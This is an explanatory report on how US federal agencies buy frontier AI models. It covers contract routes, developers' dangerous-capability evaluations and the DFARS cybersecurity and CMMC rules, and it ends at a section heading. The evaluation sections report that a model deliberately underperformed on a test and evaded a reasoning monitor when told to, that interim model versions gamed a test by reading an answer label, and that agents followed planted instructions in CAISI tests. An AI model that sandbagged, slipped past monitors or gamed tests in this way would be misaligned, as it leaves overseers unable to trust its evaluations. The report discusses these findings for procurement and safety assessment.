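# Capability disclosure and security standards in US federal purchases of AI models

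## How the federal government buys AI models and what it can ask of the seller

The United States government buys access to AI models from the companies that develop them, and it can attach conditions to the purchase. It can ask for capability disclosure, in which the developer tells the government what a model can do in areas that bear on national security, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can also hold the seller to a security standard, a set of requirements for protecting the model, its data, the systems that run it and its weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Both conditions matter most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which the government depends on private companies to supply. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford University figures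 in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

### From statute to signed contract

A purchasing rule usually goes through several stages before it binds a company. Congress passes a statute, often as part of the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, and agencies then turn it into regulation. The main regulation is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most purchases by the executive branch. The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, adds a supplement called the DFARS. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government, adds the GSAR. These regulations contain standard clauses and specify when a contracting officer (the official who can sign for the government) must insert each one. A company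 becomes bound by a clause when it signs a contract that contains it.

An executive order on federal purchasing, or a memorandum from the White House budget office, binds officials, not sellers. Its requirements apply to a seller only when the contract includes them. The one exception is that, since *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), courts have read certain mandatory clauses into contracts even when the contracting officer left them out.

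Some provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 have no effect until officials amend the FAR or the DFARS, which can take two to four years or longer, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI developers replace their leading models several times in that period. Agencies can act faster through a class deviation, an authorised departure from the regulation for a whole class of contracts, which can come before formal rulemaking. GSA issued its AI clause as a deviation (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*), effective October 19, 2026 (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

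In April 2025 the President ordered an overhaul of the FAR to strip out most text that no statute requires. Officials issued replacement text as a model deviation, and by April 2026 most agencies had stopped following the codified version, according to GAO. Formal rulemaking came later. Edwards (2026) reported in *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative* that four rules proposed in June 2026 would revise 19 parts of the FAR. The law firm Wiley described a second round, covering 16 more parts, including the one on commercial products, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Because the codified regulation may no longer match the clause in a given seller's contract, anyone who wants to know what that seller owes has to read the contract clause.

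### The routes to a model

The simplest way for an agency to get a model is to order it from the General Services Administration's (GSA's) Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of commercial products from approved vendors at prices GSA has already negotiated. GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025. In September 2026, it announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that halves the price of usage and includes GSA's AI terms. An order from the schedule is subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) and any terms GSA wrote into the underlying contract.

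Ordering from a schedule is faster for an agency but gives it less control over terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used a schedule order to obtain generative AI that helps communities draft disaster plans. Its officials told GAO that working through an existing contract limited the AI terms they could include, and that they could not require the vendor to test the system after award. Since FEMA could not require even testing of a planning tool, an agency that wanted a report on a model's cyber capabilities would be unlikely to get one. For schedule orders, that requirement has to go into GSA's master terms.

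An ordinary defence contract is subject to the FAR and the DFARS, including the defence cybersecurity clause, which binds contractors to an outside standard by citing it. But a model on general sale may count as a commercial product, and Congress has for decades pushed agencies to buy such products on terms close to those of the private market. Under Part 12 of the codified FAR, contracting officers should as far as practicable use only clauses that the law requires or that fit customary commercial practice. The 2026 defence act goes further. Greenberg Traurig notes that section 1824 limits flow-downs, the clauses a prime contractor must put into its subcontracts, in commercial contracts. A special duty to disclose dangerous capabilities is not customary in commercial software, so including one in a commercial purchase would need a firm legal basis.

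Other transaction agreements are binding contracts, but many procurement laws and regulations do not apply to them, including those on solicitation, competition and pricing. Rules on procurement ethics and national security still do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Defense Department may use these agreements for research, prototypes and follow-on production. Losing bidders have fewer ways to challenge an award. Standard FAR clauses are not included by default, and GAO points out that officials must decide which protections to include. An agreement could contain a stricter disclosure duty than any FAR clause, or none at all, depending on what the negotiators ask for and what the company will accept.

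Many agencies buy AI models through an intermediary and never deal with the developer. Carahsoft, a reseller, explains in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* that Google's Gemini for Government is available through its schedule contract. GSA also directs agencies that want Claude Enterprise to a reseller. Claude reached classified networks inside the products of the data-analysis company Palantir, and Amazon Web Services supplied the infrastructure for Claude Gov, a version that Anthropic built for national security customers. In these arrangements, the intermediary's contract with the government sets the rules. The developer has not signed that contract and owes the government only what the intermediary has passed down in its own agreement with the developer. This complicates capability disclosure, because the reseller knows only what the developer has told it about what the model can do.

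### The Pentagon awards of 2025

The best-known federal AI purchases of 2025 were other transaction agreements. On July 14 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for work on systems in which models carry out multi-step tasks. The office's release, CDAO (2025), calls them contract awards, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* uses similar language. The official notice, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), is more exact and lists a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" for each of Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a firm named AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is presumably the entity through which xAI signed, since it appears where one would expect xAI. OpenAI's award came a month earlier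 and took the same form, as HigherGov's copy of the procurement record, *HQ08832590012*, confirms.

A product already on sale can count as a prototype, because the category includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. The awards were also well under $500 million. As of December 2024, the department's leadership had to justify prototype agreements above that amount in writing and inform Congress.

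The headline figures were ceilings, the most the department may spend. The amounts it obligated, or committed to spend, were much smaller. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's award had just under $2 million obligated. The department obligated $1,999,998 to each of the other three companies, for a total of about $8 million, or one percent of the $800 million in ceilings. In March 2026 the record for OpenAI still showed about $2 million obligated, although the end date had moved to June 2027.

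A prototype agreement can still lead to a much larger deal. After a successful prototype, the department may sign a production agreement of the same type or a standard contract under the FAR, according to GAO's 2025 report *Other Transaction Agreements*. The contracting officer can award the production contract without new competition if the original agreement provided for a follow-on and certain statutory conditions are met, under a defence rule in the Federal Register (2023). The government therefore has the most bargaining power before it signs the prototype agreement, while rival sellers are still competing. The public notices for the four awards give the value, purpose and expected end date, but contain nothing about disclosure or the protection of model weights.

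In May 2026 the department also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026).

### What a buyer can ask about

A federal buyer can ask what a model can do, how the seller protects the model and its weights, and how the model behaves when it answers. These questions call for different evidence, though people often group them under the word "safety".

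Most federal purchasing guidance so far concerns whether a model's answers are accurate, stay accurate as conditions change, and are free of bias. An April 2025 Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, encourages agencies to test proposed systems before award and monitor them afterwards. The failures that officials described to GAO were also problems with answers. For example, one disaster-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. Agencies can find such faults by testing a product on their own data.

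Dangerous capabilities are harder to find by testing a model on its intended task. A model that summarises benefit claims well may also be able to write working attack code, and no test of its summaries will reveal this. Finding such capabilities takes specialised tests, often with the model's usual refusals switched off, and the developer is best placed to run them or let someone else do so. Federal standards officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist, so contracts have no agreed standard tests to cite. A clause that demands "test results" without specifying the tests would leave the seller to choose them.

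Security is more familiar to agencies, but mainly as a matter of protecting the government's data. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, told GAO that their standard security language was not sufficient to protect veterans' information. Protecting model weights is a different problem, because agencies mostly buy AI as a service and the weights stay with the developer or a cloud company. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and a security review of the servers that handle an agency's requests does not necessarily cover the research clusters where the developer keeps other copies.

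### National security systems and the bodies that write standards

The standard that applies depends partly on where the model runs. Federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552) defines a separate category of national security systems. These are information systems, run by an agency or by a contractor on its behalf, that involve intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that is integral to a weapon. The category also includes any system that holds classified information under the prescribed procedures, and systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions. Routine business applications such as payroll do not qualify as mission-critical on that last basis.

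Congress has kept the rules for national security systems separate from those for ordinary government computing since the Computer Security Act of 1987. The threats to these systems, and often the defences, are classified, so a civilian agency that publishes its standards for comment would struggle to write all the rules. A breach can also expose sources or disable weapons. One AI model can therefore fall under two sets of rules. The civilian rules apply when a personnel office uses it as an unclassified chatbot, and the national security rules apply when it runs on a classified intelligence network. OMB excluded AI in national security systems from M-25-22.

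Several bodies write the standards:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes security standards and guidance for federal systems other than national security systems. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models with developers' cooperation.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems, for which its director serves as "national manager".
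- The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) is the interagency body that sets security policy for those systems.
- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and sets security policy for their systems.
- The Defense Department writes the DFARS and its own security requirements for the cloud services it uses.
- OMB, the White House budget office, instructs agencies by memorandum and helps to direct changes to the FAR.
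- GSA writes the GSAR and the terms of its schedules, and runs FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use.

### Leverage and its limit

The government can start using purchases in this way without a new regulatory statute, because it already has the authority to decide what it buys and on what terms. A company that signs a contract has consented to those terms. The agency can enforce them by withholding payment, ending the agreement or declining to renew it, and a seller that knowingly lies to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. People outside government can also benefit, because a developer that secures its model's weights better for one customer has secured them for everybody, unless it keeps a separate model for government work.

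But these clauses bind only companies that choose to sell to the government. They don't apply to a developer that stays out of the federal market, including one that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Companies that do sell may not need the money. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024, while Congress had recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the government, according to GAO. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to show that federal revenue alone will not change a leading developer's behavior very much.

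Google offered Gemini to the government at 47 cents per agency, according to Carahsoft's listing, so companies evidently want something besides revenue from these deals. They may want future contracts, prestige or a workforce that gets used to their product; GSA counts roughly 3.5 million federal employees with expanded access to AI tools through its agreements. These motives give the government some leverage beyond its budget. That leverage is weakest over a company that would rather lose the federal market than meet a particular disclosure or security requirement, and that may be the company whose model officials most want to know about.

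## What developers already report about dangerous capabilities

A company that releases a leading AI model usually publishes a system card with it, which reports the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Some system cards are more than 200 pages long. An agency can therefore learn a good deal about a model's dangerous capabilities without a contract clause requiring disclosure. But each developer chooses its own tests, sets its own thresholds and decides what to leave out.

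In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 both reported tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, whether it can help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and how much AI research it can do by itself. Automated AI research matters because it could speed up the development of even more dangerous models.

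### How the companies grade their models

OpenAI grades models under its Preparedness Framework, which sets a High and a Critical level for each kind of danger. It rated Astra Critical for cyberattack, the first of its models to reach that level. It rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for AI research.

Anthropic uses the label "CB-1" for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A "CB-2" model could substitute for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

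CB-1 and OpenAI's High level describe much the same danger, that a model helps a novice obtain a known weapon. CB-2 and Critical overlap less, because a model also counts as Critical for biology if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human, which is different from replacing an expert. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equals or beats its earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, and that it sees no sign the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. An agency could not tell from those statements whether Opus 5.5 would count as Critical for cyberattack under OpenAI's definition.

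The definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If a contract required the seller to tell the agency when a model reached CB-2, the seller could change that duty by editing its own policy, unless the contract copied out the definition or specified which dated version applied.

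### Cyberattack

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyberattack if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working code to exploit them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored automatically. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100 percent, even when OpenAI allowed it the least reasoning. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this result, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed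 between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's security staff also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory, supervising for safety but giving no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The staff then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. Against a hardened operating system, it gained higher privileges within 12 hours.

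The outside testing firm Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 problems on Irregular's test of attacks against real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with the older model, which could help attackers with small budgets.

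Both results can be right, because Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's staff gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once. The word "many" in the definition is also open to interpretation, since OpenAI's supervised trials covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a company with more to lose from a Critical rating could have chosen the other on the same evidence.

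### Biological and chemical weapons

For the High level, OpenAI uses four tests to assess whether a model can give a novice the practical laboratory knowledge that books tend to leave out. In three of them, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the threshold is the score experts get as a group when their most common answer to each question is used.

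| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds if refusals count as successes, and, as a precaution, OpenAI treats it as High. OpenAI is considering dropping two of the three tests Astra passed, because recent models score too well on them for the results to distinguish between models.

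The Critical level covers helping experts design something new. OpenAI tests for this indirectly, for example by asking the model to predict how well altered virus shells will package their genetic material. Astra scored 0.528 on that test against a threshold of 0.600, and fell further short on a test of protein function (0.40 against 0.60). It also missed the thresholds on the other two tests. OpenAI concluded that Astra is not Critical for biology. It acknowledges that setting thresholds for the three newest tests was difficult, and says it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra would have passed the virus-shell test if the threshold had been somewhat lower.

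Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 after finding that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had led it to rule out CB-2 for that model. In November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

### Automated AI research

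The two companies measure different things here. OpenAI gives its models research tasks. In one test, a model must find the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 percent, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI cautions that this does not show that Astra could design and run training at the scale of a frontier model.

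Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its researchers. It also measures the speed of its own development and reports no sustained doubling that it can attribute to AI. No buyer could repeat that measurement, because the data exist only inside the company.

### What the companies hold back

OpenAI does not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into or give details of the attacks, because some users may not have installed a fix. It also withholds the three weapons scenarios it uses to check its biological safeguards, although it has shown them to selected outside reviewers. Its public description of the safeguards summarises a longer internal report that contains material attackers could use. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions.

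There are good reasons to keep most of this from the public, but they apply less to a government agency that can protect secrets. The Defense Department has an obvious interest in knowing whether Astra broke into an operating system that the department uses.

System cards also describe models on release, and a developer may have a stronger model in-house. On July 15, 2026, the cut-off date for its August risk report, Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally. That model was slightly stronger overall than the Mythos model then on sale. Companies sometimes give early notice. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It later said that access to the most advanced cyber functions would start with a group of testers. But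 OpenAI chose when to disclose this, and a customer without a disclosure clause would have had no right to be told.

### Reading a score

A score means little unless the buyer knows which version of the model was tested. Developers save several snapshots during training and make "helpful-only" versions without safeguards for use in tests, so the product name is not enough to identify what the agency is getting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted customers. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next release, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

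Developers can also change a model's safeguards without changing its weights. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocks by about 85 percent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted fewer false alarms and kept blocking sensitive work such as virology. An agency relying on the launch documents would still have misjudged what its staff could get from the model.

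Results also depend on the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. Astra solved 99.2 percent of the problems in a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) when allowed four tries at each. The four-try figure may be more useful for judging misuse, because a criminal who needs one success can try many times. The single-try figure is better for judging how reliably the model would help an agency's own analysts.

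Safeguards can greatly change a model's test results. In one task, OpenAI asked Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are code that shows a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 percent of the requests with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted cyber defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and weaker model, completed 5 percent with ordinary safeguards and 90 percent with Daybreak Blue. Someone who saw only the results with ordinary safeguards would conclude that Sol was better at writing exploits.

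The figure an agency needs depends on its purpose. An agency buying a general office assistant can use the 2.4 percent figure to estimate what an employee could do with it. A cyber defence team would need the 92 percent figure. Neither figure is enough for an official worried about theft of the weights, because a thief could train away the model's refusals and would avoid the company's monitoring.

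Refusals also complicate tests of knowledge. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge correctly, or 63.33 percent. OpenAI's adjusted score of 90 percent also counts as correct the 16 questions that Astra refused or only partly answered for safety reasons. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, excludes refused questions from its scores, a method that would give Astra about 86 percent. The threshold is 80 percent, so Astra falls below it on the raw score and above it on either adjustment. Testing a helpful-only version would show more directly whether Astra knows the answers, and OpenAI did so for most of its Critical biology tests. On the protein test, that version scored slightly lower, 0.35 against 0.40, so removing safeguards does not always raise a score.

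Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out an ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs could reveal more. Test design can also distort results. OpenAI retired one protein test partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software. It found this by reading transcripts, and a table of scores would not have revealed it.

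A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The experiment doesn't show that Astra hides its ability unprompted, but because it can do so when told to, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

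### What outsiders can check

Anthropic ran most of the tests reported in its Fable 5.1 card itself. It also uses outside testers, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two for that model, Frontier Design and METR.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had remote access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before release under an unpaid agreement (METR 2026). It used five tasks to judge whether the model might dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies. This evaluation would satisfy a contract that required only "independent testing before release", and the agency might wrongly assume that METR had confirmed Anthropic's verdict.

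Outsiders can learn more when a company shows them unpublished material. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It then issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Agencies could use the same approach, since a reviewer with full access can tell a buyer whether the redacted material matters without revealing it.

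METR's review of October 20, 2026 shows how much access to nonpublic material can change an assessment. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mostly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an agency that had read only that version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

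The government also tests models itself, through CAISI. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. The agreements with the developers were voluntary research agreements, and an agency that buys a model is not a party to them. To be sure of seeing unpublished results, the agency would need its own contract term or an arrangement with CAISI.

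CAISI can also test models without the developer's consent if the weights are public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8 percent for the American reference models. When CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working on, agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models. These figures measure resistance to misuse and hijacking, not how much harm a model could do once someone had got past its safeguards. The NSA has its own classified benchmark for cyberattack.

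### From test scores to real harm

Even a well-run test measures only part of what the government wants to know. A model may answer virology questions better than most virologists, but a novice using it still has to ask the right questions, understand the answers and do the lab work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks simulated the process of making a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

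That result offers only limited reassurance. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a real effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). The models tested also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now on sale.

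The trial shows that an agency should not read a benchmark score as a measure of "uplift", the extra success a person gains from using the model. OpenAI accepts this about Astra and notes that laboratory studies might change the model's High rating. But such trials take months, and Anthropic published system cards on September 1 and September 22, 2026, and released another model on November 9. A contract that required a new trial before every sale would leave the agency buying old models.

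### What a contract could ask for

Agencies would still benefit from requiring information that developers already publish. A company can revise a public system card at any time, and OpenAI changed the Astra card several times in its first month. If the same information is a contract deliverable, the agency gets a fixed version and a remedy if the information is false. When nobody can yet measure something well, an agency would do better to ask for evidence and reasoning than for a guarantee.

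| Item | Status | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, thresholds and the developer's verdict on each danger | Already published | System cards cover released models |
| Test conditions: version, attempts, tools, computing budget and safeguards | Already published | The detail varies from test to test |
| Scores from a version without safeguards | Already published | OpenAI gives them for most of its Critical biology tests |
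| Incidents during testing | Already published | Companies choose what to report; bills in Congress would make some reports a duty |
| Exact safeguard rules and settings | Available only in confidence | OpenAI's internal testers can see them, but customers cannot |
| Unpatched flaws that the model found, and how it exploited them | Available only in confidence | OpenAI and Irregular report them to the software's makers |
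| Weapons scenarios behind the biological safeguards | Available only in confidence | OpenAI has shown them to selected reviewers |
| Unredacted risk reports, including results for unreleased models | Available only in confidence | METR has seen material that the public has not |
| Full test transcripts | Available only in confidence | They can reveal flaws in a test that the score hides |
| The most the model could do in skilled hands | Not yet measurable with confidence | Published scores give a lower bound |
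| Real uplift to a novice or an attacker | Not yet measurable with confidence | The trial by Hong and colleagues left a wide range of uncertainty |
| Assurance that the model did not hold back during tests | Not yet measurable with confidence | Astra could hide this from a monitor when told to |
| The chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment | Not yet measurable with confidence | METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |

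## The defence cybersecurity clause and how an outside standard binds a contractor

The Defense Department's main cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, already requires contractors to follow a security standard that another agency wrote, NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-171. This method is called incorporation by reference. The contract names an outside document, and that document's requirements become terms of the contract. An agency that wanted AI developers to protect model weights or run a particular set of capability tests would probably use the same method and run into the same problems.

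### From a NIST document to a signed contract

SP 800-171 lists security requirements for companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Engineering drawings of military equipment are a typical example. Revision 2, published in 2020, has 110 requirements on matters such as who can log in, how the company encrypts data and what records it keeps of network activity. NIST has no power to impose them, and a firm without government business can ignore the document.

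The DFARS makes SP 800-171 binding by directing contracting officers to put clause 252.204-7012 into most defence contracts. The codified text is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), but since the FAR overhaul, officers have used a slightly different version in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). Both versions require the contractor to apply SP 800-171 to its own systems that hold "covered defense information". Covered defense information is controlled unclassified information, including technical data with a military or space use, that the department supplies for the contract or that the contractor collects, develops or stores while doing the work.

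The contract rarely includes the full text of the clause and instead lists its number and title. Under FAR 52.252-2, a listed clause has the same force as one written out in full, so a single entry can commit a company to 110 requirements.

The contractor then scores itself. It starts from 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. The score goes into a Defense Department database. Government assessors also examine some contractors directly.

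Finally, the contractor must put 252.204-7012 into every subcontract that will involve covered defence information, changing only the names of the parties, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. This applies even when the subcontractor sells a commercial product. A small machine shop that has never dealt with the Pentagon may have to meet the same 110 requirements as the prime contractor.

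NIST writes the requirements, but the Defense Department keeps some control over how they apply. A contractor can ask in writing to depart from a requirement, and the department's chief information officer (CIO) can rule that the requirement does not apply or that another measure works equally well.

### Incident reports and cloud services

A contractor must report a cyber incident to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering it. The duty applies if the incident affects a system that holds covered defence information, the information itself, or the contractor's ability to provide support, such as airlift, that the contract designates as operationally critical. An incident includes any action through a computer network that has "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system, so the contractor must report even without proof of theft. The contractor must also keep images of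 the affected systems for at least 90 days, hand over any malicious software it isolates, and give the department access for a forensic investigation on request.

The regulation gives some protection to contractors that report incidents. Officials may not treat a report, by itself, as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate, and they must protect any trade secrets it contains. They may share the information with law enforcement and with other organisations that the incident might affect. A company that expects to be punished for reporting has a reason not to look hard for incidents, and a duty to report AI incidents would create the same incentive.

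A contractor that stores covered defence information with an outside cloud company must ensure that the provider meets requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, the middle of the three main security levels in the government's cloud programme. The contractor must also ensure that the provider complies with the clause's duties on incident reports, evidence and access. In a December 2023 memorandum, the department's CIO interpreted "equivalent" to mean that a provider without a FedRAMP authorisation needs an outside assessor to confirm that it meets every requirement in the baseline. The department can therefore make the clause more demanding without changing its wording.

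If a contractor runs a cloud service on the government's behalf, a separate clause, 252.239-7010, requires it to meet the department's own cloud security requirements.

### Certification and the 2026 suspension

The Defense Department created CMMC because it did not trust contractors to assess their own compliance. The scheme mainly requires contractors to prove that they meet existing security requirements, and adds few new ones. If a solicitation specifies a CMMC level, the contracting officer may not award the contract to a company without a current status at that level or higher.

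| CMMC level | Requirements | Who assesses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 basic safeguards for non-public contract information | The contractor, every year | Officials may require it |
| Level 2 (Self) | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171, Revision 2 | The contractor, every three years | Officials may require it |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | The same 110 | An accredited outside firm, every three years | Suspended |
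| Level 3 | The same 110 and 24 more from a companion document, SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years | Suspended |

At every level, a company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. At Levels 2 and 3, a company that falls somewhat short can win a contract under a conditional status that lasts up to 180 days.

The department published the final contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) after 97 respondents commented on the draft, and began phasing it in on November 10, 2025. Phase 1 relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have made outside certification a common requirement from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended it on July 13.

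According to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, programme managers may now require only self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2. Officials must amend open solicitations that require more. For existing contracts, they must remove the requirement before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative modification. Until then, a company whose contract requires an outside certificate must still meet that requirement. The procedures do not stop a prime contractor from requiring certificates from its suppliers.

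The July class deviation ordered contracting officers to work with programme offices to remove or revise CMMC requirements, so the suspension was already binding before the September 3 memo that Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) credits with making it so. The September version did not change the CMMC text, as the security company Hive Systems explains in *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028*. That text still makes the CMMC clause mandatory from November 10, 2028 in any contract whose performance will put protected information on the contractor's systems, except purchases solely of off-the-shelf items. Until then, the programme office decides whether to require it.

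A task force had 60 days from July 13 to review the scheme, and by late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In December, a Florida firm that carries out assessments sued over the pause, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). The firm has an obvious commercial interest, but a ruling in its favour would invite similar challenges to the many clauses that agencies now issue and withdraw by deviation, including GSA's AI clause.

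### Complaints about cost and scope

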